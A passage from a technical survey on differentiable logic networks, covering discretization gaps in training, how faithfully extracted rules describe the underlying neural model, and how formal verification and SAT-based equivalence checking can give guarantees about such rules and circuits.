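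### The argument from flatter loss surfaces

Yousefi and colleagues argue that noise helps with rounding because it leads training to flatter parts of the loss surface. Rounding moves the weights, and on a flat surface this changes the loss very little.

Their proof considers the average loss over all possible noise values. If z stands for the raw weights of a node and L for the loss, this average is

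L(softmax(z/τ)) + (π² / 12τ²) · tr(H) + smaller terms.

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace, tr(H), is the sum of the curvatures along each raw weight. The factor multiplying tr(H) is π²/(12τ²), because the noise has a variance of π²/6, the second-order approximation halves it, and dividing the noise by τ divides its variance by τ². Minimizing the average loss therefore also penalizes curvature, with a factor of 0.2 at τ = 2, 0.8 at τ = 1 and 82 at τ = 0.1.

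As the formula predicts, the estimated curvature fell as τ was lowered, and the plots of the loss surface look smoother with noise. But the approximation is reliable only when τ is large, because the neglected terms grow like 1/τ³. It is therefore least accurate at small τ, where it predicts the most smoothing.

A bigger difficulty for the flatness explanation is that the gap hardly depended on τ. It was low at every temperature from 0.01 to 2, even though the factor changes 40,000-fold over that range. If flatness were the main cause, the gap should have widened at high temperatures. A simpler explanation for the low gap is that all these networks used crisp choices in the forward pass.

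Kim prefers that explanation and has two further objections to the formula. It is written for a node that outputs a mixture, but with the straight-through estimator the node outputs the result of a single gate. It also makes the loss a direct function of one node's probabilities, but in a deep network many layers lie between them.

### Kim's two gaps

Kim splits the discretization gap into two parts by adding a version of the network between the soft and crisp ones. This version uses only the most likely gate at each node but keeps the soft formulas and unrounded inputs.

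- **Selection gap:** the accuracy of the network as it runs in training, minus the accuracy of the halfway version. It comes from choosing gates.
- **Computation gap:** the accuracy of the halfway version minus the accuracy of the fully crisp network. It comes from rounding values.

Product connectives cause the computation gap, which is zero when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. On handwritten digits, the gap is only about 0.2 points because 91% of the pixels are almost black or almost white. With inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the soft and crisp outputs of an AND gate would differ by 0.22 on average.

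Kim's claim that the computation gap is irreducible applies to the product formulas used in these networks. With Gödel connectives, rounding a gate's inputs would give the same result as rounding its output, but summing the soft votes could still favour a different class than summing the rounded ones.

Kim compared four ways of training to find out what closes the selection gap. Soft-Mix is the ordinary mixture of gates, and Soft-Gumbel adds noise to it. Hard-ST is the straight-through estimator without noise, and Gumbel-ST adds noise to it. The networks had six layers, and all the inputs were 0 or 1, so only the selection gap remained. The gaps in the table are for digits at a temperature of 2, in percentage points. The last two columns show the lowest crisp accuracy across five temperatures from 0.05 to 2, in percent.

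| Method | Largest gap during training | Final gap | Lowest accuracy, digits | Lowest accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-Mix | 24 | 0.6 | 97.2 | 50.7 |
| Soft-Gumbel | 40 | 2.1 | 85.6 | 52.6 |
| Hard-ST | 0 | 0 | 97.1 | 50.9 |
| Gumbel-ST | 1.1 | 0.0 | 51.0 | 18.9 |

Only Hard-ST is guaranteed to remove the selection gap, because it uses the same gates during and after training. Gumbel-ST removes the gap only if its nodes settle. With random choices, Gerlach's 1,000-node network would still lose its whole output when argmax is applied after training. With Hard-ST, the network would output 0 during training, so the error would be visible while training could still correct it.

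Soft-Gumbel and Gumbel-ST use the same noise but have very different gaps, so noise alone is not enough to close the gap. In Kim's networks, noise alone made it larger. Kim's explanation is that mixtures let a node reduce the error with a blend of gates, none of which works well alone. With Soft-Gumbel, only 45% to 66% of the nodes in each layer had a gate with a probability above 0.9, compared with 84% to 93% with Hard-ST.

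The evidence is weaker than the largest gaps suggest. Each setting had only three runs, and the difference between Soft-Gumbel and Gumbel-ST was not statistically significant (p = 0.093). Most of the gaps had also closed by the end of training. With ordinary training (Soft-Mix) at a temperature of 1, the final gap was 0.0 on both digits and CIFAR-10. Yousefi and colleagues, however, found a lasting gap of about 3% in deeper, wider networks.

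### Where crisp training fails

Gumbel-ST failed at temperatures of 0.1 and below. On digits at a temperature of 0.05, the finished network was only about 51% accurate. When it ran with noise, it was about 11% accurate, close to guessing among ten digits. The resulting gap of about −40 points is a sign of failed training rather than successful conversion.

Kim attributes the failure to a feedback loop. At a low temperature, nearly all the gradient goes to whichever gate the noise selects. If that gate is a poor one, training can still strengthen it and make it more likely to be selected again. Hard-ST avoids this because it selects the same gate until training changes the weights.

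Kim's remedy, CAGE, changes the temperature of the backward pass according to how settled the network is. Let c be the average probability of the most likely gate, smoothed over recent steps. Then

temperature = 3 − 2.5 · (c − 1/16) / (1 − 1/16).

As c rises from 0.25 to 0.9, the temperature falls from 2.5 to about 0.77, and the gradient goes from reaching many gates to concentrating on the leading ones. With Hard-ST, the temperature doesn't affect the forward pass, because dividing all the raw weights by the same number never changes which is largest, so the gap stays at zero. CAGE raised the lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.9% to 57.6% for Hard-ST and from 18.9% to 58.0% for Gumbel-ST.

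*Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) uses a related method with two fixed temperatures. A low temperature in the forward pass keeps the choice of gates nearly certain, and a high one in the backward pass spreads the gradient.

Low temperatures may slow training more than they prevent it, so the collapse may not be a general rule. Yousefi and colleagues reached 56.6% on CIFAR-10 with Gumbel-ST at a temperature of 0.05, but needed about 600,000 steps to come close to that figure. Kim stopped after 60,000 steps and used a learning rate five times as high.

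### What a gap of zero leaves open

If a method has no gap by construction, training optimizes the crisp model itself, but that model can still be inaccurate. Hard-ST had a selection gap of exactly zero at every temperature Kim tried, yet its CIFAR-10 accuracy varied by about 7 points.

*On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* has a clearer example. Its main networks use crisp gates and crisp connections throughout the forward pass, so the circuit that runs in training is already the finished one. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, with 12,000 gates per layer:

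| Layers | Gates | Random wiring | Every gate linked to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48,000 | 50.6 | 53.6 |
| 50 | 600,000 | 50.2 | 56.1 |
| 150 | 1.8 million | 47.9 | 56.5 |

The discretization gap is zero in every row, but the randomly wired networks still become less accurate as they grow, apparently because their paths merge. An early gate then affects nearly all the outputs, and the corrections it receives from them are weak or cancel out. In the other design, each gate takes one input from its own chain of earlier gates and the other directly from the image, so the chains stay separate.

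Neither kind of network is readable. In a 100-layer version of the better design, 88% of the gates only copy a value from the previous layer, but the remaining 12% still amount to more than 100,000 gates.

A short, accurate rule with no gap can also be wrong. Suppose in the training data for the houseplant, the leaves droop exactly when the soil is dry. The rules water ← dry and water ← drooping then fit the data equally well, and straight-through training could produce either one with no gap. But leaves also droop when a plant has had too much water, and the second rule would then give it more.

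## Extracted rules as an explanation of the model

A person who extracts the rule water ← dry from the half-trained houseplant model can use it to make three different claims:

- **Description:** The model waters the plant when the soil is dry, and only then.
- **Reason:** The model watered the plant this morning because the soil was dry.
- **Replacement:** The rule can take over the model's job.

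Rules used to describe a model need high fidelity to it on the inputs that matter, or a proof that they always agree with it, while rules used to replace the model need good results on new cases and don't have to agree with it at all. On the bank marketing data, for example, the crisp rules scored higher than the soft MLLP they came from. That makes them a better classifier, but they must have classified some customers differently from MLLP.

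A reason has to cover only one prediction, but researchers in logic-based explanation hold it to a strict standard. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* and *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, both from 2026, build on logical entailment, which means that whenever the stated conditions hold, the model must give the same answer, whatever the other inputs are. Suppose the dryness was 0.9 this morning and the leaves were upright, so the model's output was 0.54 and it watered the plant. "The dryness was above 0.84" is a correct reason, because the output is then above 0.5 whatever the state of the leaves. "The dryness was above 0.5" is not correct, because the model would not have watered at 0.7. A good reason also contains no unnecessary conditions. Anchors, a popular method that looks for such rules by testing altered versions of a case, guarantees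 neither correctness nor minimality.

### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against explaining one model with another. An explanation that matched the model on every input would compute the same thing, so people could use it in place of the model. Any other explanation is wrong about the model on some inputs. With 90% agreement, it is wrong about one decision in ten, and Rudin concludes that people can then trust neither the explanation nor the model.

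Even a rule that matches a model's predictions may not explain how the model makes them. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Most models of this kind use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. A rule that mentions race could therefore match the predictions of a model that never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica was wrong to conclude that COMPAS depended on race from a simple model it had fitted with race as an input. COMPAS is secret, so outsiders cannot easily settle the question. Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

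A perfectly faithful rule set can in principle replace the model, but it may be too long to read, since a single neural DNF node can require 184,756 rules. It may also be slow to run. Baugh and colleagues found that their neural policies ran much faster than the equivalent logic programs, so there can be good reasons to keep running the network and use the rules to explain it.

Rudin advises training an interpretable model from the start. Three rules about age and past crimes predict arrests as accurately as COMPAS. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that such models cannot adequately handle many real problems, so researchers also need tools that explain a finished model. Whether an interpretable model is enough probably depends on the data. Rudin's claim that simple models lose little accuracy is mainly about tables with meaningful columns, and even there, conversion lost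 substantial accuracy on chess endgames and letter recognition.

### Which model makes the decisions

Thresholding turns a differentiable logic model into crisp rules after training, so Rudin's criticism of explanations produced after training may apply to those rules too. Researchers often suggest that differentiable logic escapes this criticism because its structure is already logical, and Baugh and colleagues cite Rudin when they write that rule-based interpretations are more faithful than post-training explanations. In their paper, thresholding lowered F1 by as much as 0.316.

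A more useful test is whether the extracted rules, rather than the trained network, make the decisions. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) uses this test and counts ∂ILP as exact because the user keeps the extracted rule and discards the network. Logic Tensor Networks fail the test. They use logical rules to guide training, but neural networks still compute the predicates, and training produces no separate crisp rule.

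If the crisp rules themselves make the decisions, they describe the system exactly. They still need their own accuracy test, because the extracted program can be wrong even when the soft model is right. In the rerun of ∂ILP on undirected edges, every soft model was right but only 19% of the extracted programs were.

If the soft model keeps making the decisions, the rules are an approximation until someone proves that they match it exactly. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) correctly claims an exact match for its own networks only if every neuron meets a certain requirement; otherwise, the formula is an approximation with a measurable error. But the paper overstates the limits of other methods when it calls the fidelity gap of extraction after training irreducible, since NN2Rules extracts its rules after training and reached 100% fidelity on two datasets.

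A network whose weights are close to 0 or 1 may still behave differently from the rules extracted from it. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), which trains networks to carry out algorithms step by step, reports nearly crisp parameters but notes that they do not establish that the network matches the extracted program on runs of arbitrary length.

### Fidelity in logic explained networks

Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Explained Networks*, measured fidelity directly. Their networks take concepts that people can understand, such as "the bird has a black wing", each with a value between 0 and 1. Training and pruning encourage the network to use only a few of them. Extraction then works as follows:

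1. Run the network on a dataset and round every concept and every output at 0.5.
2. For each case with the output "yes", write an AND of its rounded concepts, leaving out those that pruning removed.
3. Delete duplicates and join the rest with OR.

Suppose a network answers "yes" to the inputs (0.2, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.3). These inputs round to (0, 1) and (1, 0), which gives the formula "(not a and b) or (a and not b)".

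The researchers tried three designs. The ψ network allows each neuron only a few inputs and combines formulas from all the neurons. The μ network selects one set of concepts for the whole network. The ReLU network keeps all its connections and selects concepts separately for each case. Earlier the same year, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, had presented another design, in which concepts compete for weight through a softmax and a penalty on entropy favours using few of them. The table gives fidelity on new data, in percent:

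| Task | ψ | ReLU | μ | Entropy-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival after intensive care | 51.6 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 79.1 |
| Is a country an electoral democracy? | 69.7 | 96.4 | 94.7 | 90.9 |
| Is a handwritten digit even or odd? | 65.7 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Bird species | 77.3 | 89.3 | 95.2 | 99.9 |

In Ciravegna and colleagues' results on the intensive-care data, the ψ network's rules agreed with the network about half the time, as random guesses would. This does not support their claim that the explanations from an interpretable-by-design network "will perfectly match the classifier predictions". The decision trees in the comparison had a fidelity of 100% because their rules make the predictions.

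Part of the loss comes from rounding the concepts. Barbiero and colleagues point out that the inputs (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) both round to (0, 1). If the network outputs "yes" for one and "no" for the other, no formula over the rounded concepts can match both outputs. Splitting a concept into finer ones, such as "slightly raised" and "very high" blood pressure, can separate such cases, but it makes the rules longer.

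Ciravegna and colleagues also trained their networks to imitate a separate black-box model on the intensive-care data. The rules' fidelity was 56% for ψ, 74% for ReLU and 88% for μ.

### Recent measurements

Fidelity still varies widely in newer work. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) extracts rules from a simple kind of graph neural network and compares its method, AXSGC, with an earlier one, LogicXGNN. The first three datasets are networks of scientific papers that cite one another, and the fourth is artificial:

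| Dataset | AXSGC fidelity | AXSGC rules | LogicXGNN fidelity | LogicXGNN rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |
| BAShapes | 100% | 6 | 100% | 4 |

More rules did not mean a closer match. On all three citation networks, the shorter rule set was also the more faithful one.

A model that ranks items needs a different measure. *Modeling Behavioral Patterns in News Recommendations Using Fuzzy Neural Networks* (2026) compares a fuzzy network's ranking of articles with the ranking from its crisp rules. The rules can only label each article true or false, so their ranking has many ties. The correlation between the two rankings tended to rise with the extraction threshold, but above 0.8 the rule assigned every article the same value and no longer ranked them.

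Other papers still infer fidelity from accuracy. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) reports 96.3% accuracy for a network and 94% for the rules extracted from it, and treats the rules' accuracy as a sign of high fidelity. If both figures come from the same cases, the network and the rules could disagree on 2.3% to 9.7% of them.

The same problem affects a clinical study from July 2026. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, in *From MLPs to Logic*, trained one network to recognize breast cancer and another to recognize diabetes. They fitted a decision tree to each network's predictions, turned the tree into rules and compiled the rules into a new network that can only follow them. Then they pruned the rules by several methods. One method estimates each rule's average contribution to the compiled network's predictions and keeps the rules that contribute most. It gave the smallest sets, whose accuracies are in the last column:

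| Task | Original network | All rules | Pruned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.94 | 0.89 (14 rules) | 0.92 (4 rules) |
| Diabetes | 0.77 | 0.72 (31 rules) | 0.73 (8 rules) |

Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity but do not report a value for it. From the accuracies alone, the four breast cancer rules could disagree with the original network on 2% to 14% of cases, and the eight diabetes rules on 4% to 50%. Because this kind of pruning uses only the compiled network's predictions, it may have moved the rules closer to the original network or further from it.

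The study is stronger evidence that the rules can replace the original network than that they explain it. Removing a single breast cancer rule lowered the compiled network's accuracy from 0.89 to 0.36, which shows that this network runs on the rules. A clinician can therefore read the rules behind the compiled network's decisions, but cannot assume that the original network follows the same rules. Alsowail and colleagues warn against reading the rules as an exact representation of the original network.

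### Disagreement on rare cases

Extracted rules can have high average fidelity and still disagree with the model on every case in some group. Suppose a model flags 100 of 10,000 patients because of a rare drug reaction, and the extracted rules never flag anyone. Fidelity is 99%, but the rules disagree with the model on every patient it flagged. In a specialist clinic where 30% of patients have the reaction, fidelity would fall to 70%.

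Extraction methods can produce this pattern because they drop rare cases first. Barbiero and colleagues rank the ANDs by how many cases each one covers, then add them to the formula in order until its accuracy on validation data stops improving. An AND that covers three cases in 10,000 can improve accuracy by at most 0.03 percentage points. Ciravegna and colleagues suggest leaving out infrequent ANDs because they may reflect outliers. Leaving them out is sensible if the aim is a short rule that captures the main pattern, but someone may need an explanation of an unusual patient's treatment.

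Average fidelity is also hard to interpret when there are many classes. If the 200 species in the bird data are equally common, a formula that always returns "no" for "is this an albatross?" matches the network's output for about 99.5% of the birds. Barbiero and colleagues report a fidelity of 99.86% on this task without stating how they averaged over species. If they scored each species as a separate yes-or-no question, a formula could miss more than a quarter of the birds that the network assigns to its species. Reporting fidelity separately for each predicted class would show whether this happens.

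### Several rule sets for one model

Different rule sets can have perfect fidelity to the same model. On BAShapes, one method extracted six rules and another extracted four, and both sets matched the network on every test case.

Some rule sets look different but always give the same answers. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) compares learned rules for networks of genes with the true ones. One true rule is that gene 15 becomes active if gene 7 is active. The system learned two rules instead:

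- Gene 15 becomes active if gene 7 is active and gene 10 is not.
- Gene 15 becomes active if genes 7 and 10 are both active.

Together, the rules mean the same as the true rule, but a reader could easily conclude that gene 10 matters. The problem remains even if the rules themselves make the predictions, because when both genes are active, the rule that fires mentions gene 10 although gene 7 is enough. So a rule that fires gives a correct reason, but not always a minimal one. *No silver bullet* argues more generally that interpretable models also need explaining, and adds that "interpretable" has no rigorous definition.

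Other rule sets agree only on the available data. For example, water ← dry and water ← drooping agree if the leaves in the data droop exactly when the soil is dry. Only a new input, such as dry soil with upright leaves, can distinguish them. If two rule sets agree on every possible input, no input can distinguish them, and a reader may as well take the shorter one.

Researchers sometimes measure how much the rules change when they repeat both training and extraction. Barbiero and colleagues counted how often the same concepts appeared in the formulas from five runs. Consistency was 100% on the task with even and odd digits, 36% on the bird task and 29% on the intensive care task. Each run trained a new network on partly different data, so these figures don't show how many ways there are to describe one model.

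Conversely, many models can fit the same rule set. The rule "if the soil is completely dry, water the plant" allows a model to do anything when the soil is moist. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) calls a rule set exhaustive if it allows at most one output for each input. The paper also warns that "fidelity" in the literature often means agreement with the training data, not with the network.

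### Uses for approximate rules

Approximate rules can still help people find faults in a model. Ciravegna and colleagues give the example of a rule that identifies a wolf by snow and trees, which suggests that the training pictures were biased. A developer can check by showing the model a wolf on grass. If the model fails, the fault is real even if the rule had low fidelity. But Rudin points out that a developer with a faulty model and an incomplete explanation has two models to troubleshoot.

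In scientific discovery, fidelity may matter even less. A biologist can treat an extracted rule about two genes as a hypothesis and test it in the laboratory, where the result doesn't depend on whether the rule described the trained model correctly.

When the rules are meant to describe the model, researchers can publish them with their fidelity, broken down by class, and a description of the test data. They can also list the exceptions. If the rules and the model disagree on 50 of 1,000 test cases, the rules plus a list of those 50 cases match the model on the whole test set. The list doesn't cover new cases, but a system can run both the rules and the model and warn the user whenever they disagree. A warning means the rules don't explain that decision. Without a warning, the answers match, but the model may still have used different inputs from the rules, as in the COMPAS example.

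### Changing behaviour by editing rules

When people can read a rule, they may try to correct it. Suppose the owner of the houseplant changes the extracted rule to "water if the soil is dry and the pot is not standing in water". If the soft model still controls the pump, the edit won't affect watering until the owner runs the crisp rule instead or writes the change back into the model's weights.

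Baugh and colleagues did edit their extracted rules by hand and convert them back into networks, using a corridor task with three doors. They changed how an episode ends, so that the agent had to use its "toggle" action, which normally opens doors, on the goal. In one version the agent had to do this from in front of the goal, and in the other while standing on it. An ordinary neural network trained on the original task failed at both versions. The edited networks finished both in the fewest possible steps without any retraining.

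This works because a neural DNF network whose weights are all 6, −6 or 0 corresponds exactly to a set of rules. Writing the rules back doesn't restore any of the soft model's behaviour that was lost in thresholding. The edit also changes only the part of the system that the rules describe. In the corridor task, a separate network still turned the agent's view into the true-or-false inputs, and the researchers reused that network unchanged.

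Other soft models don't let a user edit each rule separately. In the DRUM model with one sub-model for "uncle", the wrong chain brother–aunt shares its weights with the two correct chains. Setting the weight for "brother" to zero also deletes brother–father, and setting the weight for "aunt" to zero also deletes husband–aunt. The user can cross out the wrong rule in the extracted list, but cannot remove it from the model without losing a correct one, unless they add a second sub-model.

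## Extracted rules as a guarantee about the model

It is easy to check that the rule water ← dry never waters a plant in wet soil. The half-trained houseplant model sometimes does, if the leaves are drooping, so the proof holds for the rule but not for the model. Whether such a proof also holds for the model depends on what it proves and on whether the rules are sound or complete.

### Which claims carry over

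Suppose someone extracts two rules from a soft model that controls a fire alarm:

- alarm ← smoke
- alarm ← heat, gas

Two claims about these rules are easy to prove:

- **Always:** The alarm sounds whenever there is smoke.
- **Never:** The alarm doesn't sound when there is neither smoke nor gas.

The "always" claim holds for the model if the rules are sound, meaning that the model predicts everything they derive. The rules derive an alarm whenever there is smoke, so the model would predict one too. The "never" claim holds for the model if the rules are complete, meaning that they derive everything the model predicts. The rules derive no alarm without smoke or gas, so the model would not predict one either.

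The wrong property doesn't help, as two possible soft models show:

| The model sounds the alarm for | The rules are | "Always" claim | "Never" claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| smoke, or heat | sound but incomplete | true | false for heat alone |
| smoke with heat, or heat with gas | complete but unsound | false for smoke alone | true |

The wording of a claim can mislead readers about which property it requires. "The alarm always stays silent when there is neither smoke nor gas" requires completeness, despite the word "always", because it rules out a conclusion. Some claims require both properties. Suppose the rules also control sprinklers, and someone proves that under the rules the alarm sounds whenever the sprinklers start. If the model starts the sprinklers, complete rules start them too, so the rules also sound the alarm. The rules must also be sound to guarantee that the model sounds it.

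Safety requirements are often "never" claims, such as that a model never predicts a certain diagnosis. Extracted rules can prove such a claim about the model only if they are complete, meaning that they derive everything the model predicts. The usual extraction from Neural-LP and DRUM is not complete. When the threshold made DRUM's rules sound, they derived at most about 6% of the model's predictions, so a proof that the rules never derive the diagnosis leaves the rest unchecked. Wang and colleagues consider formal guarantees especially important where safety is at stake or the law requires an explanation. Their rules for a single dataset support "never" claims about that dataset, but the claims may fail if new facts are added.

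Lossless rounding in Gödel logic preserves both kinds of yes-or-no claims, including, as Bizzaro and Daniele note, the results of further deductions from the formula. A user can also work with two imperfect rule sets. For the neural DNF node with five conditions, one threshold gave a sound rule, which supports "always" claims, and another gave a complete rule, which supports "never" claims. The two rules differ on seven of the 32 possible inputs, and for those inputs they do not determine the node's answer.

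### Letting the crisp rules decide

If the crisp rules make the decisions, a proof about them applies to the system in use, whether or not they match the soft model. The discretization gap is then only a loss of accuracy, which was small on average for MLLP but large for some neural DNF models. Ordinary test data are enough to measure this loss.

The proof still covers only what happens after the rules receive their inputs. If the smoke input comes from an image network, the alarm will sound whenever the network detects smoke, but the network may miss smoke that is there.

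Another option is to run the rules and the model together. If the alarm sounds only when both trigger it, every "never" claim about the rules also holds for the combined system, however badly the rules describe the model. If either can trigger the alarm alone, every "always" claim about the rules holds for the combined system.

### Evidence from random tests

When nobody can prove that the rules are sound or complete, random tests can put an upper bound on how often the rules disagree with the model. If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 0.1% and 3,000 tests, that is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So if 3,000 tests find no disagreement, the rate is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. In general, the bound after n tests without disagreement is roughly 3/n, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million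 tests.

A proof about the rules then gives a weaker result about the model. If the rules never sound the alarm without smoke or gas, the model sounds it without either on fewer than about 0.1% of inputs, because the model and the rules disagree on every such input.

This guarantee holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs, and the tests can miss a small group of inputs entirely. If a group makes up one input in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 tests include none of it, so the rules could be wrong about the whole group and still pass.

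Even a small rate of disagreement between the rules and the model also adds up over many decisions. At 0.1% per decision, the chance of at least one disagreement in 1,000 independent decisions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Decisions may not be independent, since one wrong action can lead an agent into a series of unfamiliar situations. In that case, the only safe upper limit on this chance is the sum of the separate rates, which is 10% for 100 decisions but 100% for 1,000, where it is useless as a guarantee.

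Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, discuss a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They say one could conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is about three per million miles. They also warn that such inferences can be wrong, for example if other drivers get used to these cars and become more aggressive around them.

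### Decisions far from the threshold

If rounding never shifts a score by more than ε, it cannot change a decision when the soft model's score is more than ε from the threshold.

- If s is above t + ε, then c is at least s − ε, which is above t.
- If s is below t − ε, then c is at most s + ε, which is below t.

Every decision with a score further than ε from the threshold therefore stays the same.

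In the houseplant example, the crisp rule says "yes" when the dryness is above 0.5, so the dryness reading can serve as the rule's score. The largest difference between this score and the soft model's occurs when each reading is either 0 or 1, so there are only four cases to check:

| Weights w₁ and w₂ | Largest shift ε | Soft scores with a guaranteed decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 | below 0.1 or above 0.9 |
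| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.05 | below 0.45 or above 0.55 |

The half-trained model in the first row never scores above 0.76, so the margin condition guarantees none of its "yes" decisions. Many of them are still "yes" after rounding, but proving this requires a different argument.

When a model predicts the class with the highest total, and rounding can shift each total by at most ε, rounding cannot change the prediction if the top class leads by more than 2ε. The lead must be this large because the top total could fall by ε while another rises by ε. In the logic gate network where rounding could shift each class's total by 80 votes, the lead must exceed 160 votes to guarantee the same prediction.

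The condition requires a proven limit on the shift, since tests may miss the largest possible shift. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) obtains such limits for circuits, here meaning parts of a neural network that reproduce some of its behaviour. The method joins the full network and a candidate circuit into one larger network that outputs both sets of scores. A verification program then proves that the scores differ by at most a chosen amount for every input in a neighbourhood of a given one. The same construction could compare a soft model with its crisp version, but each proof would cover only one neighbourhood.

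### Exact equivalence checking

If both systems are crisp circuits, a computer can in principle settle whether they always agree. The standard method builds a third circuit, called a miter:

1. Feed the same inputs to both circuits.
2. Join each pair of corresponding outputs with an XOR gate, which outputs 1 if they differ.
3. Join the XOR gates with OR.

The miter outputs 1 exactly when the circuits disagree. A satisfiability (SAT) solver then searches for an input that produces a 1. Any such input is a counterexample, and a proof that none exists shows that the circuits are equivalent.

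For example, a miter can compare the two learned rules for gene 15, taken together, with the single true rule. No combination of values for genes 7 and 10 makes the miter output 1, so the learned pair is equivalent to the true rule.

Users don't have to trust the solver. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes solvers that check each solution they find against the original formula. When there is no solution, they produce a proof that a separate program can check. They can also return "unknown".

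Running time is the main limit. Kondratiev, Gribanova and Semenov (2026), in *Efficient Parallel Algorithm for Decomposing Hard CircuitSAT Instances*, note that building the miter's formula takes time proportional to the number of gates, and that solvers handle many industrial formulas with tens or hundreds of thousands of variables. But circuits for multiplication and sorting can be too hard for them at much smaller sizes.

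Kondratiev and colleagues compared circuits for different sorting methods, which always give the same result. A leading solver failed to finish any of the comparisons in the table within 24 hours. They then split each problem into smaller ones and ran them in parallel:

| Numbers to sort | Input bits | Processor cores | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 numbers of 2 bits | 28 | 36 | 36 minutes |
| 9 numbers of 4 bits | 36 | 36 | 16 hours |
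| 13 numbers of 3 bits | 39 | 180 | 13 hours |

With 28 input bits, a computer could test all 268 million inputs. For pictures with thousands of bits, there are too many possible inputs to test, so the check depends on whether the solver can exploit the circuits' structure.

Two circuits are easier to prove equivalent if they resemble each other. *ReVEAL* (2025) describes SAT sweeping, which runs both circuits on sample inputs to find internal nodes that seem equal, then proves these smaller equalities one by one and merges the nodes. For multipliers, *ReVEAL* first identifies the design a circuit follows, then compares the circuit with a verified template of the same design.

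Equivalence checking suits the steps after discretization. For example, it could confirm that simplifying a logic gate network didn't change any answers. Comparing the crisp network with the soft one would first require encoding the soft network's arithmetic, because its nodes output fractions.

### Proofs about logic gate networks

SAT solvers can also check whether a single crisp network has a desired property. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, tested whether changing only a person's gender or ethnicity could change a network's answer.

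Their method gives the solver two copies of the network and has it search for two people who differ only in the sensitive attribute but receive different answers. At least one answer must have a confidence above κ, where confidence is the winning class's share of all the votes. If no such pair exists, the network is fair by this definition for every possible person, including people who are not in the data. The researchers then searched for the lowest κ at which no such pair existed.

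The experiments used networks trained on five datasets about credit, income, law school and criminal records. Each network had three layers of 50 to 300 gates, so the largest had 900 gates. Each query took less than ten seconds for one of the largest networks, which was trained on criminal records. But on the German Credit data, which has 16 attributes, most networks with more than 100 gates per layer remained unsolved after eight hours, so the number of gates alone is a poor guide to the difficulty. Adding gates to the output layer slowed the solver much more than adding them to earlier layers, because the solver has to compare the vote totals.

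A proof of this kind can be true only because no valid input meets its condition. In a similar test, Kresse and colleagues allowed small changes in numerical attributes such as age. When they allowed larger changes on one of the income datasets, the lowest safe κ was so high that no valid input reached it. When testing fairness, they confirmed that at least one input reached each κ they reported.

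These proofs are about the crisp networks, which are the ones in use. To apply them to the soft networks, someone would have to show that rounding doesn't change the answer to either input in any pair. The confidence levels would need a separate argument, because rounding changes the vote totals.

The networks are also far smaller than image classifiers, which can have millions of gates. Kresse and colleagues cite earlier work on ordinary neural networks for similar data, where a direct encoding could verify only one network, even with a three-day limit. They did not run an experimental comparison, partly because they could not reproduce another group's running times.

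### Proofs about the soft model itself

Some properties of the soft model can be proved without extracting any rules. For instance, the half-trained houseplant model's output never falls when either reading rises. At any given dryness, the output is therefore highest when the leaves droop fully, and even then it is below 0.5 whenever the dryness is below about 0.28. So the model never waters when the dryness is below 0.27, and by the same reasoning with upright leaves, it always waters when the dryness is above 0.84. These claims are weaker than the ones the crisp rule suggests, but they are true of the model.

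Verification programs do something similar for larger networks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explains how these programs test whether small changes to an input can change a classifier's answer. They look for the smallest lead the right class has over its rivals anywhere in a region around the input. If that lead is positive, the answer is the same throughout the region.

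Finding the exact minimum lead is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Many programs instead compute a lower bound on it. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. If it is negative, the network may still be safe, because the bound may be too loose.

Checking either a neural network or a set of crisp rules can be very hard. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows how to build any SAT formula into a neural network with ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. Checking that network is at least as hard as solving the formula. Checking a crisp circuit is also a SAT problem, so any advantage of circuits has to show up in practice.

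### Repairing a controller until the proof succeeds

The clearest recent evidence of such an advantage comes from controllers, which choose actions repeatedly as a situation develops. In *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) use gradient descent to train controllers that compile directly into logic circuits. On five simulated movement tasks, these controllers earned rewards competitive with those of standard neural networks.

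*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, November 2026) presents ReachECO, a method for proving learned controllers safe and repairing them when the proof fails. The method divides the possible situations into cells, and the circuit chooses one action for each cell. From a set of starting situations, ReachECO computes a region guaranteed to contain every situation the system could reach by the next step, then repeats the calculation. If no region includes an unsafe situation, the controller is safe.

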